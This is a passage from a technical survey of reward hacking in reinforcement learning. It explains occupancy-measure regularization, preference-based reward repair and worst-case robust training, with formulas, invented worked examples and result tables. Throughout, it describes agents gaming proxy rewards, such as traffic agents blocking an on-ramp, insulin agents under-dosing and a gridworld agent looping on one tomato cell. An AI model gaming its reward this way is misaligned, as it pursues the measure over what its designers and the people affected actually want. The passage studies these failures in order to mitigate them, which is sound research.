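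*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also scales rewards by its base policy, but differently. Its evaluation excludes runs in which a policy reaches situations that the base policy never visits, and separately reports how much time the policy spends in such situations. The average may therefore leave out some of the worst behaviour, such as stopping permanently on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

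Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between velocity and commute-time rewards in the merge task, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. Both results can be correct because Pan and colleagues compared the totals of whole runs by agents trained on the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared the rewards at individual moments while the cars imitated human drivers.

In the language-model papers, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill measure how well a policy maximises the reward it is given, so a high score does not show that the policy avoids reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare learned rewards with the true reward on 500 recorded runs. The coefficient describes the reward function, not the behaviour of an agent trained on it.

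Comparisons between remedies are safer when the results come from a single paper. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* both include new runs of Laidlaw and colleagues' approach in their own versions of the tasks, so each compares it with a newer method under the same rewards and base policy.

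## Keeping the policy close to a base policy (2024–2025)

Laidlaw and colleagues reworked the suite's tasks to test a remedy for reward hacking. Their agent trains on the proxy reward but loses reward for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. In traffic, for example, human drivers rarely park on an on-ramp, so an agent that blocks the ramp receives a large penalty.

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2023), a workshop paper, introduced the method and tested it on a gridworld and on simulated automated cars. *Correlated Proxies*, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, added a definition of reward hacking, a mathematical guarantee and tests on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators.

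### Proxies defined by correlation

A designer usually writes a proxy with typical behaviour in mind. An engineer who rewards speed is thinking of people driving normally, when faster traffic means shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this idea. Run the base policy, record the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R at every step, and calculate their correlation:

r = E[ (R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ · (R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ]

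E is the average over the situations and actions that the base policy visits, J is the base policy's return under each reward, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward from step to step. If r is above zero, R̃ is an "r-correlated proxy" for R.

The definition excludes the exact negative of the true reward, which has a correlation of −1. It doesn't limit how far the proxy and the true reward can differ in situations the base policy never reaches, which is where agents tend to find exploits. Two older approaches were stricter. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward. Other researchers assumed that the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed amount, but a car parked on a ramp can make the error in the velocity reward arbitrarily large.

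The definition also covers rewards learned from human ratings. If the learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 0.8.

Reward hacking occurs, on this account, when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

A proxy is "hackable" if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the base policy as the threshold because a designer whose trained agent falls below it might as well have used the base policy. Under this definition, an agent that finds a loophole but still does slightly better than the base policy is not hacking its reward. An agent that trained badly and earns little of either reward can also fall below the threshold, so it is worth checking that the proxy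 reward went up.

### Why speed correlates with commute time here

Laidlaw and colleagues found that all their proxies correlated positively with the true rewards, including velocity in the traffic task, for which Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation. In that task, Laidlaw and colleagues compared single steps by cars imitating human drivers, while Pan and colleagues had compared whole runs by an agent trained on the proxy.

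These invented figures show how both results can be right. The figures for the trained agent come from the earlier example of blocking an on-ramp.

| Situation | Average speed | Average time for 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving, quiet road | 28 m/s | 36 s |
| Human driving, busy road | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Trained agent, run in which its cars merge | 24 m/s | 42 s |
| Trained agent, run in which its cars block the ramp | 27 m/s | 60 s |

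Higher speed goes with shorter trips among human drivers, because both depend on how busy the road is, but with longer trips in the trained agent's runs, because both depend on whether the agent blocks the ramp. Neither paper separates the effect of the policy from the effect of comparing whole runs instead of single steps. The policy probably matters more, since human drivers almost never produce high speeds and long trips together.

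Velocity is therefore a proxy for commute time only relative to a base policy that drives normally. Laidlaw and colleagues also plotted the rewards of agents trained on each proxy without a remedy for reward hacking. In every task, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards disappeared, and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

### A lower bound on the gain in true reward

The main theorem gives the least true reward that a policy π can have gained over the base policy:

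[J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

- The left side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy.
- The first term in the braces is the gain in proxy reward, measured in the same way.
- 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain. It is zero for a perfect proxy.
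- χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from that of the base policy.

The formula for the last quantity is

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Dividing by μ_base makes a visit count for more the rarer it is under the base policy. If the new policy goes somewhere that the base policy never goes, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

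Suppose that r is 0.8 and that training has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least

(1 − √(0.36 × 1)) / 0.8 = 0.5

standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the result is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, always with a proxy gain of one standard deviation.

| Correlation r | χ² = 1 | χ² = 2 | χ² = 4 |
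|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.19 | No guarantee |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The guaranteed gain always shrinks as the proxy gets worse (as r falls), because the growing penalty under the square root more than offsets the increase in the factor 1/r.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.
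2. Subtract r times the rescaled true reward from the rescaled proxy. What remains is the proxy's error, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy.
3. A new policy can raise the average error by seeking out situations where the proxy is too generous. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can raise it by no more than the error's standard deviation times √χ².
4. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward. Dividing by r gives the bound.

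The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the example with χ² = 1 is the best possible case. A policy that moved equally far for a proxy gain of only 0.5 would have no guarantee. The theorem gives a guarantee only when the proxy gain is more than 60% of √χ² if r is 0.8, or more than 95% if r is 0.3.

When the theorem does promise a gain, it understates it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which goes on to train agents against the worst reward consistent with the correlation, derives a different bound:

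true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the proxy gain and both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, it gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. But both bounds rise above zero at the same point, when g exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²), so they agree about which policies are certain to be improvements.

### From the bound to a training objective

Nobody can maximise the true reward without observing it, but a designer can maximise the lower bound. This amounts to maximising

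J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²)

The coefficient λ sets how much the objective penalises the agent for departing from the base policy. An agent that copies the base policy has a bound of zero, so the policy that maximises this objective has a bound of at least zero. This policy therefore cannot be worse than the base policy, provided the designer used the right λ and the training found the best policy.

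The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will be any better than the base policy. For every value of r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, and others in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of task a designer has, so Laidlaw and colleagues rely on experiments. The bound is also no help if the only way to improve is to do something the base policy never does.

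Another difficulty is that λ depends on r, and calculating r requires some observations of the true reward. These observations need only cover the base policy's behaviour, not untried policies, so a city might survey commute times for a few weeks of ordinary traffic.

### Small changes in dosing, large changes in glucose

The usual KL penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities that the model in training and an earlier version give to each response, so it penalises differences in actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which also covers the states that the actions lead to.

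They use the glucose task to show why this matters. An agent trained to save money on insulin can give slightly less than the base policy at each step, so a dose-by-dose comparison would show little difference. But the shortfall recurs every five minutes, and the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

This can be illustrated with an invented numerical example, based on one of Laidlaw and colleagues' proofs. Suppose that a patient's glucose is either healthy or high, and that once it is high, it stays high. At each step in the healthy state, the base policy has a 1% chance of giving too small a dose, which sends the patient into the high state. A new policy has a 2% chance of doing so. Nearly all patients start healthy, and γ is 0.99.

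| | Base policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of too small a dose, per step | 1% | 2% |
| Discounted share of time in the healthy state | 50% | 33% |

The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.004 for their actions in the healthy state, but 0.056 for their distributions of states. If γ is closer to 1 and the chances of too small a dose are correspondingly lower, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero, but the patient still spends a third of the time healthy instead of half.

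Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any penalty on actions from a broad family that includes KL and χ², however the penalty is scaled. For each penalty and scaling, there is a task in which a policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. They construct the task after fixing the penalty, so the result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that penalising actions fails in any particular task.

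For an ordinary chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are the same because the state is the user's prompt, which does not depend on the model, so only the response can differ. This may be why the penalty on actions "seems to work okay", as the speaker says in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

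### Why χ² and not KL

Their theorem calls for χ², whereas the usual penalty for chatbots is KL. The two differ most in how they treat rare situations. Suppose that a new traffic policy spends half its time with a car parked on the ramp, and compare base policies that do this more or less often:

| Base policy's time with a parked car | KL divergence | √χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
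| 0.1% | 2.8 | 15.8 |

When parking becomes 50 times rarer under the base policy, the KL penalty grows three- to fourfold and the χ² penalty seven- to eightfold. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour is, so a large enough proxy reward can outweigh it more easily than the χ² penalty.

### How the algorithm works

It is easy to compare two policies' actions in a given state, since both networks output probabilities. Occupancy measures are harder to compare because nobody has a formula for how often a policy visits each traffic pattern or glucose history. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the difference with a second network called a discriminator. Each round of training has five steps:

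1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions of both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy each record came from. It outputs a number d(s, a), which is high for records typical of the current policy and low for records typical of the base policy.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's records.
4. Replace the proxy reward in each of those records with R̃ − (λ / √χ²) · (e^d − 1).
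5. Update the policy with PPO, using the new rewards.

The discriminator learns by minimising

E_π[ log(1 + e^(−d)) ] + E_base[ log(1 + e^d) ]

and at the minimum, d equals log(μ_π / μ_base). So e^d is how many times as often the current policy visits a situation as the base policy does.

Suppose λ is 0.01, χ² is 4, and the current policy lets glucose reach some high level 20 times as often as the base policy. The agent then receives a penalty of (0.01 / 2) × 19 = 0.095 on each visit. That is almost two standard deviations of the proxy reward in this task, since Laidlaw and colleagues put the standard deviation at 0.05. A situation that is equally common under both policies carries no penalty. One that the current policy visits half as often as the base policy earns a bonus of 0.0025, which gives the agent a small incentive to return to normal behaviour.

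Because the penalty is exponential in d, a small error in the discriminator can make it enormous. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty, and they discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Training crashed when they removed the cap, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. The cap weakens the link with the theorem, under which the penalty for going somewhere the base policy never goes would be infinite. In the pandemic task, the cap was only slightly above one standard deviation of the proxy reward.

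In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact ratio and found that they matched well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is more critical, reporting that the original code updates the discriminator too few times in each round and that agents still reach some situations the base policy never visits. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced the time agents spent in those situations. The paper found no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but notes that the discriminator may have missed them.

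### Results in the three simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties on actions, on states, and on states and actions together. They tried a range of coefficients for each and trained five agents per setting. The table gives the median true reward at each method's best coefficient. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
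| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| KL on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| χ² on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| KL on states | −1,340 | −10.24 | −58,400 |
| χ² on states | −2,180 | −10.68 | −54,700 |
| KL on states and actions | −1,250 | −11.73 | −48,900 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

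Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the base policy, by a factor of 25 in traffic. Every penalty prevented this or nearly did. The better of the two χ² occupancy penalties closed about 84% (traffic), 16% (pandemic) and 86% (glucose) of the gap between the base policy and the agent trained on the true reward.

The glucose result is the strongest evidence for penalising occupancy. Every occupancy penalty clearly beat the base policy, while the action penalties produced agents slightly worse than the base policy, as expected from the argument about small changes in dosing. In traffic, penalising actions also worked well and closed about 73% of the gap. Blocking the ramp means braking where a human driver would accelerate and then staying stopped at every later step, so it probably shows up clearly in the actions.

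The case for χ² over KL is weaker. χ² did slightly better in the traffic and glucose tasks, but KL on states was the best method in the pandemic task, where it closed 21% of the gap.

The small gain in the pandemic task is probably due to the proxy, which omits political cost. The agent can therefore learn to improve on the base policy only in health, economic cost and the smoothness of its decisions. The penalty keeps the agent's political cost from rising far above the base policy's, but gives the agent no reason to reduce it. An agent trained on the true reward, which includes political cost, scored far higher.

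In the tomato grid, the χ² occupancy penalty scored 9.17, compared with 5.86 for the base policy and 8.54 for training on the true reward, so training on the true reward does not set a strict upper limit. In the chatbot task, χ² scored 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy.

### Sensitivity to the coefficient

The coefficient has to be large enough to prevent hacking but small enough to let the agent improve. For χ², Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven values in each simulator, from 1% to 100% of the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The table shows the median true reward for the best χ² penalty in each task, which was on states and actions in traffic and glucose and on states alone in the pandemic.

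| λ / σ_R̃ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59,100 | −12.59 | −164,000 |
| 0.02 | −58,200 | −11.25 | −127,000 |
| 0.05 | −54,400 | −10.88 | −93,000 |
| 0.1 | −1,350 | −10.99 | −55,000 |
| 0.2 | −1,150 | −10.68 | −48,000 |
| 0.5 | −1,380 | −10.78 | −51,000 |
| 1 | −1,850 | −10.73 | −113,000 |
| *Base policy* | *−2,280* | *−12.26* | *−72,600* |

In the traffic simulator, the median agent's performance fell sharply when the penalty was reduced from 0.1 to 0.05. At 0.1 the median agent drove well, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30,000, so at least one must have failed badly. At 0.05 the median agent was about as bad as one with no penalty. In the glucose simulator, the true reward deteriorated more gradually as the penalty weakened.

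Laidlaw and colleagues say that χ² and occupancy penalties tend to work over a wider range of coefficients than penalties on actions. This is true of χ² in traffic, where penalising actions beat the base policy at only the two strongest settings. It is less clear that χ² works over a wider range than KL, since in glucose each beat the base policy over about a fivefold range when applied to states and actions.

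The results table reports each method at the coefficient with the highest true reward. A real user could not choose the coefficient this way, because a user who could measure the true reward of every trained agent would have little need for a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls this selection method infeasible in practice. The user would also have to decide whether to penalise states alone or states and actions together, and the wrong choice gives poor results. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone closed only 7% of the gap.

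Choosing coefficients by true reward probably does not explain why χ² did well against KL. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 13 or 14 coefficients for KL in each simulator and only seven for χ², so KL had more chances of a lucky result.

A user might also manage without the true reward. The best coefficient was 0.2 in all three simulators and in the tomato grid, so tuning it on one task and reusing it on the others would have worked well, provided the user also chose the right form of penalty. A more cautious value of 0.5 would have done fairly little harm, as the agents still closed 67% of the gap in traffic, 15% in the pandemic and about 74% in glucose.

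But these values do not fit the theorem well. A coefficient of 0.2 is right for a correlation of 0.98, which few designers could claim for their proxy. If the real correlation is lower, the penalty used to train the best agents was too weak for the guarantee to apply, yet the agents still improved.

The results at the strongest setting, 1, do not match the theory either. The penalty there is always at least as large as the gain in proxy reward, because that gain never exceeds √χ² standard deviations. An ideal agent would therefore gain nothing by leaving the base policy. The actual agents did better than the base policy in traffic and much worse in glucose. The glucose agents count as hacking their reward by the threshold alone, but their poor results are more likely due to errors in the discriminator, which a strong penalty magnifies.

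### When no coefficient works

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) used four gridworlds, including the tomato grid, to test whether a suitable coefficient λ exists. For each grid, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that hacked the observed reward, and an "oracle" trained on the true reward. They estimated each policy's observed return and occupancy measure from 1,000 runs, then looked for a λ that would rank the oracle above the other two. They repeated this with ten random seeds. In many cases, no λ did so, whether they used KL or √χ².

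Two conditions explain why. Let J be a policy's observed return and D its divergence from the safe policy, with subscripts O for the oracle, H for the hacking policy and F for the safe one. The oracle beats the safe policy only if

λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O

When the hacking policy has both a higher observed return and a higher divergence than the oracle, the oracle beats it only if

λ > (J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O)

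Suppose the observed returns are 5 for the safe policy, 8 for the oracle and 20 for the hacking policy, and the divergences from the safe policy are 2 for the oracle and 5 for the hacking policy. For the oracle to score highest, λ would have to be below 1.5 to beat the safe policy and above 4 to beat the hacking policy, which is impossible. If the hacking policy's divergence were 12, any λ between 1.2 and 1.5 would work. The method therefore needs hacking to diverge much more from the safe policy than good behaviour does, in proportion to the extra proxy reward it brings. If the oracle is at least as far from the safe policy as the hacking policy is, no λ works.

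This test is harsher than actual training, in which the agent can settle on a policy between the safe one and the oracle. Its result also depends on the safe policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy for the tomato grid was already good, except that it took a random action 10% of the time, so an agent could improve a lot without visiting unusual states.

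## Repairing a proxy with preference comparisons (2025)

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty keeps an agent close to a base policy but leaves the faulty proxy unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which corrects the proxy using judgements about which of two runs is better.

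Chatbot developers already train models on such judgements, usually by learning the whole reward from them. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can take a great many comparisons. PBRR needs fewer because it starts from the designer's proxy, which can be wrong about only a few situations even when it leads to terrible behaviour, such as blocking the on-ramp.

### The repair loop

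PBRR treats the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, g:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and g is a neural network. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent with PPO on the current reward, which in the first round is the unmodified proxy.
2. Run the agent k times and the base policy k times.
3. For every pairing of an agent's run with a base policy's run, record which one is better. This gives k² comparisons.
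4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far, and start again with the corrected reward.

The researchers chose a different k for each task. The last column below shows the number of simulated steps per training batch multiplied by the number of batches.

| Task | k | Comparisons per round | Training steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 8 million |
| Tomato grid | 19 | 361 | 100,000 |
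| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 | 1.5 million |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 384,000 |

Whole glucose runs took up too much memory, so the researchers cut each 20-day run into thirds and compared those.

### Why the loss favours lowering rewards

To learn from comparisons, PBRR needs a formula that connects rewards with preferences. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in RLHF:

P(run 1 is preferred) = σ(r̂(run 1) − r̂(run 2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

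and r̂(run) is the total discounted reward of a run. If two runs have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one is ahead by 2, its chance is 88%.

The network g learns by minimising a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- **L_pref** is the usual RLHF loss. It is large when the corrected reward gives a low probability to the recorded preferences.
- **L⁺** applies to pairs that the reward already ranks correctly. It discourages g from changing the reward there.
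- **L⁻** applies to pairs that the reward ranks wrongly. It discourages g from raising the reward of the better run, so g has to correct the order by lowering the reward of the worse one.

Both λ₁ and λ₂ equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the two extra terms matter less as the reward improves.

Raising the better run's reward would satisfy the comparison equally well, but it could stop the agent from trying anything new. This invented example, modelled on one in the paper, has three options. The agent starts with the exploit, the base policy always picks the option in the last row, and a comparison shows that the base policy's option is better.

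| Option | True reward | Proxy | Proxy after lowering the exploit | Proxy after raising the base policy's option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Untried option | 9 | 8 | **8** | 8 |
| Base policy's option | 4 | 5 | 5 | **11** |

If g lowers the exploit's reward, the agent moves on to the untried option, which is the best of the three. If g raises the reward of the base policy's option, the agent copies the base policy and never finds anything better. The researchers prove that in such a task with n options, PBRR needs one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 on average.

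They built that task to suit the method, and they also describe a case where the method fails. Suppose a fourth option has a true reward of 12 and a proxy reward of 3. After the first repair, the agent picks the untried option, which beats the base policy's option, as the reward predicts. The comparison reveals no error, so the reward stays the same and the agent never tries the fourth option. PBRR therefore works best when the proxy gives bad behaviour too much reward, rather than giving good behaviour too little.

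### One repair of the on-ramp reward

In the earlier invented merge example, the average speed is 24 m/s and the average commute is 41.7 seconds if the ramp cars merge. If they block the ramp, the figures are 27 m/s and 60 seconds. For simplicity, a run's total proxy reward here is its average speed.

An agent trained on velocity blocks the ramp, while the base policy, which imitates human drivers, merges. The merging run is better on commute time, but the proxy gives it a probability of only σ(24 − 27) = 0.05 of being preferred. If g lowers the blocked run's score from 27 to 21, the probability rises to σ(24 − 21) = 0.95. L_pref for this pair, the negative log of that probability, falls from 3.05 to 0.05.

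Raising the merging run by 6 points would reduce L_pref as much as lowering the blocking run does, but L⁻ penalises it, which affects what the agent learns next. Suppose the automated cars could also merge more smoothly than human drivers do, averaging 26 m/s with a commute of 38.5 seconds. With blocking lowered to 21, smooth merging has the highest reward and the agent can learn it. If human-style merging had been raised to 30 instead, the agent would have earned more reward by imitating the human drivers. The difference would be smaller in the simulator, because the two ways of merging share many situations and a correction to one would partly apply to the other.

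A comparison of whole runs also does not show which part of the worse run made it worse. Blocked runs have cars stopped on the ramp and unusually fast traffic on the highway, so g could fit the comparison by lowering the reward for either. If it lowered the reward for fast traffic, the next agent might slow all the cars down, and later comparisons would have to correct that. The researchers suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results.

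### Results against other methods

The closest earlier method comes from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), which also adds a learned correction to an existing reward. The PBRR researchers compared PBRR with their own version of this method and with four others, all trained with PPO.

| Method | Reward | Runs compared | Penalty for leaving the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
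| PBRR | Proxy plus correction | Agent with base policy | No |
| Residual reward model | Proxy plus correction | Agent's own runs | No |
| Residual reward model with penalty | Proxy plus correction | Agent with base policy | Yes |
| RLHF | Learned from scratch | Any runs by the agent or base policy | No |
| RLHF with penalty | Learned from scratch | Agent with base policy | Yes |
| Penalty alone | Proxy | None | Yes |

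The second and fourth methods train several copies of the reward network and pick the pairs on which the copies disagree most.

After two repairs, PBRR had a clearly higher true reward than every other method in the pandemic task (12,482 comparisons), the glucose task (3,042) and the tomato task (722). In the traffic task, also after 722 comparisons, RLHF did as well as PBRR. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every other method in all four tasks and did much better than the base policy. The paper plots the final scores but doesn't tabulate them.

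Those results are averages over three random seeds. The researchers later ran six more seeds for each of the five methods that use comparisons, though for fewer rounds in the three practical simulators. They dropped the two best and two worst seeds and averaged the other five. PBRR was significantly better than each of the other four methods in at least one round of every task except traffic. That is a lenient standard, since each task had several rounds in which a difference could appear. More convincingly, PBRR's average was at least as high as every other method's in all four tasks from the second round on.

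The researchers chose the form and coefficient of the penalty-only method's penalty by true reward, which gave that method an advantage. But in traffic they chose the largest coefficient they had tried for that form of penalty, so a larger one might have done better. They say that PBRR never used such privileged information, but they chose its network size and learning rate with comparisons that included runs by an agent trained on the true reward. A real user would not have those runs. They tuned the learned rewards in the other methods the same way, so this probably did not favour PBRR over them.

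### Why the other methods fell behind

Cao and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, with good results. In a button-pressing task, it reached 100% success, while fine-tuning the same starting reward stalled at 20%. One starting reward was for moving the robot's hand towards an object and the object towards its goal. A robot that follows this reward makes some progress, so comparing its runs is informative.

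In the tomato grid, the proxy leads the agent to the sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The comparisons favour runs that pass more tomatoes on the way, so the residual model raises the reward around that path, and the agent never explores the other half of the board. PBRR also compares the agent's runs with those of the base policy, which waters tomatoes elsewhere.

The researchers' version of the residual model may also have been weaker than the original. Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 and rescale the starting reward to a similar size. The researchers mention the limit but not the rescaling. Without rescaling, the correction could be too small to cancel a large proxy reward.

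RLHF failed differently, by creating a new case of reward hacking. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, it had learned to reward every step into a cell with a tomato, although the true reward in this version counts only the first visit. The agent therefore stayed in one such cell. RLHF's scores also rose and fell from round to round, so a user who could not measure the true reward would not know when to stop.

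The researchers removed parts of PBRR to see which ones mattered:

- With L_pref alone, it did worse and was less stable in all four tasks.
- Removing only L⁺ or only L⁻ hurt in the pandemic and glucose tasks. L⁺ mattered more in the first and L⁻ in the second. In traffic and the tomato grid, either term was enough.
- Adding the full loss to the two residual methods did not make them as efficient as PBRR, except in traffic. The choice of runs to compare therefore matters too.
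- Using pairs of the agent's own runs for half of the comparisons slowed early progress in the tomato and pandemic tasks and lowered later scores in glucose, but eventually gave a better result in the pandemic task.

The researchers also trained new agents from scratch on the repaired rewards. In the three practical simulators, these agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training for longer did no harm in traffic and helped in the pandemic task. In the glucose task the true reward eventually fell, so the repaired reward evidently still had a flaw that an agent could exploit with enough training. The researchers advise training a new agent for no longer than the agents used during the repair were trained, a limit that a user can apply without knowing the true reward.

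### Harsh proxies and weak base policies

PBRR's loss assumes that the proxy is either right or too generous, so the researchers tested PBRR on three proxies they describe as pessimistic. In the tomato grid, the proxy penalised the agent for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible score but needed more comparisons. In traffic, the researchers removed the reward for speed, and PBRR repaired the proxy in one round.

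The pandemic proxy, whose penalty for critical cases is 20 times too small, is a weaker test because PBRR can correct it by lowering rewards, as it was designed to do. Reducing a penalty never lowers a run's reward, so this proxy gives too much reward to runs with many critical cases. The researchers still call it pessimistic because it undervalues strict restrictions that prevent illness.

The proxy needs to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato grid, PBRR did not come close to the best score. They suggest learning the reward from scratch in such cases.

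PBRR also needs a base policy, but replacing that policy with an untrained network made little difference to the results. The researchers conclude that the base policy needs to visit a useful range of situations but doesn't need to perform well. This removes a major limitation of the penalty method, which needs a decent base policy. However, an untrained policy is only harmless in a simulator, since collecting runs for comparison from a real patient would mean giving them random doses of insulin.

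### What the theorems cover

The main theorem bounds regret, the total amount by which the policies used for comparison fall short of the best policy. Regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T at most, so four times as many rounds would roughly double the bound. Up to a constant factor, this matches the bound for an earlier preference-based method by Pacchiano and colleagues. The theorem assumes that a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires PBRR to compare a different pair of policies whenever comparing the agent's policy with the base policy would reveal too little. The researchers turned this step off in the four main tasks because finding the best pair is intractable there. They tested the full algorithm on three random tasks with six states each, where regret grew more slowly than √T, though they used a much smaller margin for uncertainty than the theorem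 requires. For the simpler version, they prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the base policy, assuming error-free comparisons that cover every possible run. This guarantee is very weak if the base policy is an untrained network.

### Comparisons answered by a formula

The researchers simulated every preference answer instead of asking people. They calculated each run's true reward and drew the answer at random from the Bradley–Terry model. Every task in the suite has a written true reward, so they could generate as many answers as they needed. If a person took one minute to compare two 192-day epidemics, a single round of the pandemic task would take 104 hours. Running that round for five methods with nine seeds each took about 281,000 answers, which would take a person more than two years of full-time work.

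The simulated judge picks the better run 99.3% of the time when two runs differ by 5 in true reward. In the pandemic runs by Laidlaw and colleagues, the base policy was about 17 points ahead of the agent trained on the proxy, before discounting. The researchers tested noisier answers only in the tomato grid. A slight increase in noise had no effect, but PBRR did worse when they doubled the noise setting, which would reduce a judge's accuracy from 90% to 75%.

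People might also judge the runs by a different standard. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discuss evidence against the usual assumption that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collects more reward. People may instead prefer the stretch whose decisions come closer to the best available. The PBRR researchers agree that this describes people better, but calculating it in their simulators would take too much computation. They used whole runs because the two standards agree for runs that start and end in the same state. However, that holds only in simulators without randomness, and some of theirs, such as the pandemic simulator, are highly random. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues study whether people can learn to state their preferences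 in the way an algorithm assumes.

The simulated judge also discounts later rewards by 1% per step. Each comparison in the glucose task covers almost a week, but the discounting makes the first 25 hours count for 95% of the result. A doctor would be unlikely to ignore dangerous glucose levels on the third day. In the pandemic task, the judge always applies the specified political cost, which real people might weigh differently.

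Even with willing human judges, someone would have to train and run the agents. In the glucose task, each round of training uses about 14 years of readings from one simulated patient. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise the same problem for preference learning in general, and call repeated training and sampling impractical where running a policy is expensive or unsafe.

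## Worst-case rewards, and language models that write policies or rewards (2026)

Reward repair needs someone to compare runs, but the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, does not. It assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that assumption.

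The first of the two language-model papers from 2026 uses the same simulators as hard control problems, and the second uses their rewards as targets to reproduce. Neither paper is designed to provoke reward hacking.

### Training against the worst reward that fits the proxy

Liu and colleagues start from Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Many reward functions fit this description, and the agent tries to raise the lowest return its policy could earn under any of them.

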